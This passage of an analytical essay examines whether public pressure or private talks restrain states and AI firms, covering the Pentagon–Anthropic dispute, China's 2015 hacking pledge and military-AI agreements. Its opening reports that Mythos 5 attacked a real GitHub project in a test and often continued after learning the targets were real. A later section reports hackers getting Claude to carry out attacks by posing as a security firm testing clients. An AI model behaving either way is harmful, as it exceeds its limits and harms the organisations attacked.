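Britain was still working with Anthropic. On 23 October the institute and the company published a joint review of a July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project on GitHub during a security test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute found the model often continued such attacks even after learning that its targets were real people. Such findings are useful for any model still in use, even after a newer version exists.

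### The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use

The Pentagon already had a version of Claude and wanted Anthropic to drop its conditions on the model's use. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in detail, largely from emails and documents that both sides submitted.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

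Both sides made their positions public during the negotiations. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. That month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Press reports citing unnamed sources described the contract talks. In their emails, Amodei and Michael both complained about the "noise".

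Hegseth met Amodei privately on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. People often misremember this ultimatum as public. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. President Trump announced the first penalty at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline.

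| Threatened in the meeting on 24 February | What followed |
|---|---|
| Label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" | Hegseth announced the label on 27 February and formally imposed it on 3 March |
| Stop Anthropic from working with anyone affiliated with the department | Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic |
| Stop Anthropic from working with other agencies | Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology |
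| Alternatively, use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions | The government chose the other penalties |

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different procurement laws. It told one court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

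The courts disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that one of the two laws did not apply because it concerned sabotage by an adversary. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the separate designation under the other law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority held, over the dissenting judge's objection, that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent.

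The California injunction still blocks the wider penalties, but the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Samuel Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

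### Did publicity make a settlement harder?

In a memo of 2 March recommending the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" during private negotiations. The California court relied on this complaint when it found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out. The appeals court's majority concluded that the company's refusal of the contract term had prompted the order and that its public advocacy had played no part, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

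Publicity brought on the penalties if the California court is right, but if the appeals court is right, Anthropic would have faced its designation even if it had refused quietly. The order of events only partly settles the question. Hegseth had already threatened nearly all the eventual penalties two days before Amodei's public refusal, so that statement can't have been their original cause. The January essay and the February interview came before the threat and could have contributed to it. But the department had been asking for the same contract term since the autumn, which suggests that it would have pressed Anthropic anyway.

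Publicity more clearly made it harder for either side to give way. Once Hegseth had required the same term in every contract, an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one. After his essay, Amodei could not accept the term without disappointing the employees and customers who had taken his red lines seriously. Trump then called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth wrote that his decision was "final". All of this increased the extra loss from yielding in public (a in the earlier inequality) for both sides.

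Negotiations continued even after Hegseth had signed the designation. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," adding that he was running out of time. The court took the email as evidence that the department did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. The email also suggests that lawyers could still find wording both sides might accept, and that the public quarrel had constrained Trump, Hegseth and Amodei more than it had constrained the people drafting the contract.

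That same day, a news site published a leaked memo that Amodei had sent to employees on 27 February, in which he called much of the Pentagon's and OpenAI's messaging "just straight up lies". The leak may have made the talks harder, but it is not known whether it ended them.

Other agencies wanted Anthropic's help enough to keep talking to it despite its feud with the Pentagon. On 17 April, Amodei had what the court's ruling describes as "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials about Mythos. News reports at the time said that the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

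### What each side was able to concede

The studies of prisoners suggest that targets give up low-value items first, and both AI disputes fit this pattern. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 when a newer version already existed, and Washington restored selected American organisations' access to Mythos 5 before it let foreigners use either model. Anthropic gave up most of its military restrictions but refused to give up two.

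The Pentagon dispute is the better test because it avoids the circular reasoning that weakened the Chinese evidence. Every version of Anthropic's policy for the department had prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, so outsiders could have identified these limits as high-value before the dispute began.

Private talks removed most of the restrictions, while the government's penalties have so far removed neither of the remaining two. This doesn't by itself show that private pressure works better, because by the time the government imposed penalties, only the restrictions Anthropic cared about most were left. The Red Cross example has the same selection problem.

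Earlier cases also suggest that a bargain tends to fail when negotiators cannot deliver what they offer. Kissinger, for example, offered trade benefits that Congress controlled. In June 2026, by contrast, Lutnick could lift his own department's controls and Brown represented a company that could change its safeguards, and they reached an agreement in under three weeks. In March, Michael could negotiate contract wording, but he may not have been able to reverse a ban the president had just announced.

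The EU's case supports this more weakly. Anthropic said it could not share Mythos without the US government's permission, and the June order showed that the government could stop it. But ENISA waited more than two months for access after the order ended, so permission can't have been the only obstacle, unless the government kept an informal veto. Such a veto is plausible, because Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on access for foreign partners. The Commission was therefore right to talk to the US government as well as Anthropic, although it apparently had little to offer the Americans in return.

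## Can either approach restrain states' military and covert use of AI?

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift its limits on what the military could do with Claude. Other governments may instead want a state to promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as stealing trade secrets or choosing targets without human approval. Attempts to win such promises are recent, so the best evidence comes from an older dispute over China's covert hacking of American companies.

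### Indictments, a sanctions threat and a pledge

In February 2013 a security company that FireEye later bought published APT1, a report that blamed years of corporate theft on Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. According to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, and within months Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance allowed Chinese state media to accuse Washington of hypocrisy.

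The United States then added penalties. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking American firms, the first such charges against another government's personnel. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on hackers, and by the end of August newspapers reported that his officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese people and companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* quotes Obama as calling the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" nine days before he and Xi Jinping announced a deal.

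The sanctions threat was therefore largely public, while the bargaining was private. Earlier that September, Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of closed talks. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial gain. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, according to Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, and officials were to review the results twice a year.

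The pledge's wording made it easier for Xi to yield. China had always denied stealing trade secrets, and because the pledge applied equally to both countries, China could agree to it without admitting anything. The pledge also did not cover ordinary spying, so China gave up only one use of its hackers. With Xi beside him, Obama asked, "Are words followed by action?" (Los Angeles Times, 2015), and he still threatened sanctions on hackers who persisted (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*).

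### Why the hacking fell, and for how long

FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it found 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them on the networks of American organisations. These counts come from Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

| Month | Break-ins | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 | One month before the charges |
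| July 2015 | 40 | Two months before the agreement |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | Eight months after the agreement |

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word. But FireEye noted that the decline had begun more than a year before the agreement, and attributed it to a mixture of Xi's military reforms, the exposure of Chinese operations and American pressure.

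These figures suggest that the agreement could have had a larger effect than FireEye allows. The count fell by just over 40% in the fifteen months to July 2015, then by almost 90% in the next ten months. FireEye suggests that hackers may have held back before the state visit to avoid bad publicity, but the visit can't explain why the count was still so low the following May. The threat of sanctions and the agreement came too close together to separate their effects.

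The count may also exaggerate the decline. FireEye could see only some networks, and break-ins often go unnoticed for months, so the latest figures are the most likely to be too low. The data can't distinguish hackers who hide better from hackers who have stopped. After a report exposed one group's main tool in late 2014, the group began using replacements, some built to avoid detection. Another group seemed to give up on American targets but kept hacking in Taiwan, India and Japan. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) quotes a FireEye analyst, Will Glass, who thought China was "recalculating" how to use its hackers and had not stopped using them.

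Some American officials gave more credit to the criminal charges. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who had overseen the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, stressed the 2014 indictments. The decline did start at about that time, but Xi was also taking control of China's scattered hacking units and punishing officials who used state resources for themselves. A Lawfare commentary raises the possibility that American accusations served this campaign. If so, publicity helped Xi discipline subordinates he already wanted to control, much as #Freethe20 seems to have helped one group of American officials against another.

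The improvement did not last. In November 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still supporting such theft, and in December the Justice Department charged two men with hacking for China's Ministry of State Security and accused China of breaking its 2015 promise. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less goodwill to protect. The concession was probably real, but China could reverse it without saying so, and it seems to have held for three years at most.

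Public accusations alone drew only denials in 2013, but the hacking declined after the United States added public penalties, and private talks then produced a pledge. This history does not fit the common view that open condemnation makes a target more resistant.

### Anthropic accuses a Chinese group

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The company had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. They had got Claude to cooperate by presenting the attacks as a security firm's tests of its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and said that a small number of the attacks succeeded.

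Chinese officials responded to Anthropic's accusation as they usually do, by saying that China opposes hacking and punishes it. The accusation was easy to dismiss because Anthropic had published little technical evidence that outsiders could use to confirm the link to Beijing. Its report was also only public criticism with no penalty attached, since a company cannot indict anyone or freeze a foreign official's assets. Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts and warned their targets, which disrupted the campaign but won no concession from China.

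There is little sign that China has changed its behaviour since. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still complaining about "dangerous" Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He did not say whether he meant attacks by the Chinese government, and he made the remark while arguing that America should keep its lead in AI.

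A drop in Chinese misuse of Claude would be hard to interpret. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude on its own systems, but no AI company can watch a hacking group that switches to a model it runs on its own computers. An observer at Anthropic might mistake that switch for restraint.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China reached their best-known agreement on military AI at a bilateral meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024, where Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had already adopted this policy, so China made the concession.

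A year later, in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the systems that states use to command their nuclear weapons, including systems that contain AI. It urged nuclear powers to publish policies to that effect and, where national security allowed, to tell other states voluntarily how they were carrying out those policies.

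The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear weapons state either opposed it or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

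Biden and Xi reached their agreement in a meeting, while the nuclear powers would not accept a resolution that a large majority supported. This contrast supports the common view less than it first seems to, because the two texts ask for different things. Biden and Xi's statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution covers whole systems of command, control and communications, which can include the sensors that warn of an attack and the software that sorts their data. A government could leave the launch decision to humans and still want AI for those tasks.

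Britain and France voted no even though the resolution's preamble quotes their "long-standing policy" of keeping humans in control of critical nuclear decisions, so the principle itself was not the obstacle. In October 2026, India's delegate also told the UN that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026)).

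The United States probably voted against the 2025 UN resolution on military AI more because of a change of president than because of any backlash. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that it had supported a similar but broader resolution in 2024. The Trump administration objected that the new text could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The General Assembly still adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5.

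Neither the statement nor the resolution is legally binding, and neither provides for inspections. No nuclear power lets foreigners examine the software in its nuclear command centres, and none is likely to. The two countries also gave up little, since neither the United States nor China had shown any wish to let a computer launch its missiles. The statement may still be useful, because a general who wants to automate more of the system now has to argue against the leader's public position. The Assembly also cited the statement when it urged other states to make similar declarations.

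States without nuclear weapons have kept up the public pressure. In early December 2026, at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 75 states called on the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals entirely under human control. All nine countries known or believed to have nuclear weapons stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

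In late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with serious AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent had held preparatory talks with Chinese officials. In November he said the dialogue was under way and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

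The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that use AI. This goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear because he described the agreement in the same interview as covering only "major" military actions. A strike by a single drone might count as a military decision but not as a major action.

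VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both Bessent's account and a vaguer one from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". That phrase could refer to civilian AI as much as to weapons.

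| | What it covers | Who accepted it | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China | No procedure |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | All nuclear command systems | 118 states, none of them a nuclear weapons state | Voluntary reports |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Military decisions, or perhaps only major actions | The United States and China, by Bessent's account | No published text |

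Kennedy and Khrushchev also kept their deal over Turkey secret, but both sides knew which missiles had to be removed. Trump and Xi have not disclosed any exact meaning they settled on in Shenzhen. If they didn't settle on one, each country can later claim that its weapons comply.

Washington also seems to have offered nothing for the Chinese promise. That same week it tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in other countries (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). Bessent insisted the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI. Separating the two may have made it easier to agree on a principle, but it leaves China with no reward for keeping its promise and no penalty for breaking it, whereas the 2015 hacking pledge had sanctions behind it.

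Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and all three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Rules that accuse nobody

Most public diplomacy on military AI aims to set a general norm and names no violator. Publicly accepting such a norm does a government little damage because it doesn't have to admit any wrongdoing. Refusing also does little damage because nobody has accused it of anything. The UN votes on AI are therefore poor evidence of how well public censure works.

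The talks on autonomous weapons show how far norm-setting has progressed. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that these weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

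On 21 November a conference in Geneva on the UN's conventional weapons treaty gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026 (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations only a month earlier.

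The majority could not prevail because the conference decides by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" that rule to prevent progress. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

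Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate a treaty without the states that object, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same gap. It would bind many governments that are unlikely to build the most advanced weapons anyway.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a general statement about AI safety and sets no rules on what armies may do. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*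 (2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

A norm with no penalty can still make later censure more effective. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so critics can accuse an army of killing civilians, but states have not yet agreed on a rule on human control. Once such a rule exists, critics can show that a named state broke it, and complying gives the state a clear way to end the criticism.

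### Why military AI is harder

Campaigners for prisoners and emigrants could usually tell whether they had won, because a freed prisoner comes home and border officials can count emigrants. With military AI, outsiders may not even know what they are asking a government to stop. Public information often does not show how involved a human was in a particular attack. Two identical drones can follow different rules, and an operator may be able to change those rules with a software update after an inspector has left.

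A government can also comply in form only. An officer with three seconds to review each target is "involved" in the decision but may approve almost everything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

The earlier inequality can be adapted to show how much secrecy matters. A government that has promised to stop, and could secretly carry on, keeps its promise when

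d × (p × c + s) > v

Here d is the chance that others catch the government cheating, and the other letters mean the same as before. With the worked example's expected penalty of 6, loss from exposure of 2 and v of 4, the government keeps its word only if d is above one half. If the weapon is worth 10 to the government, it will cheat even when detection is certain, because the most it can expect to lose is 8.

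Military AI tends to make this worse in every respect. Detection is unlikely, and v is high because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. According to Liao, the Chinese army wants AI so that it can act faster than its opponents. Each side may therefore cheat out of fear that the other is cheating, even if both would prefer that neither did.

The expected penalty is also small for the strongest states. In 2015 the United States could threaten Chinese companies because they needed access to American customers and banks. Few governments could do the same to the United States, and it can cut foreigners off from its leading AI models, as it did in June 2026. Even Iran, a much weaker country with inspectors at its nuclear sites, has resisted censure and sanctions for years.

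China's hacking pledge was fairly easy to check because data theft leaves traces on the victim's network, where a private firm can look for them without China's permission. A promise not to use AI against another country's hospitals or power stations would be checkable in the same way, though investigators would still have to work out who was responsible. A promise about software inside a command centre would be harder to check because outsiders would need the state's permission to inspect it.

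Compliance with the incident channel between Washington and Beijing can be only partly checked. If an American AI system causes serious damage in China, Chinese officials will know whether they received a warning, but neither government can easily tell what the other has kept quiet about at home. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the September announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't define which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Until the two governments define these terms, neither can show that the other failed to give a required warning.
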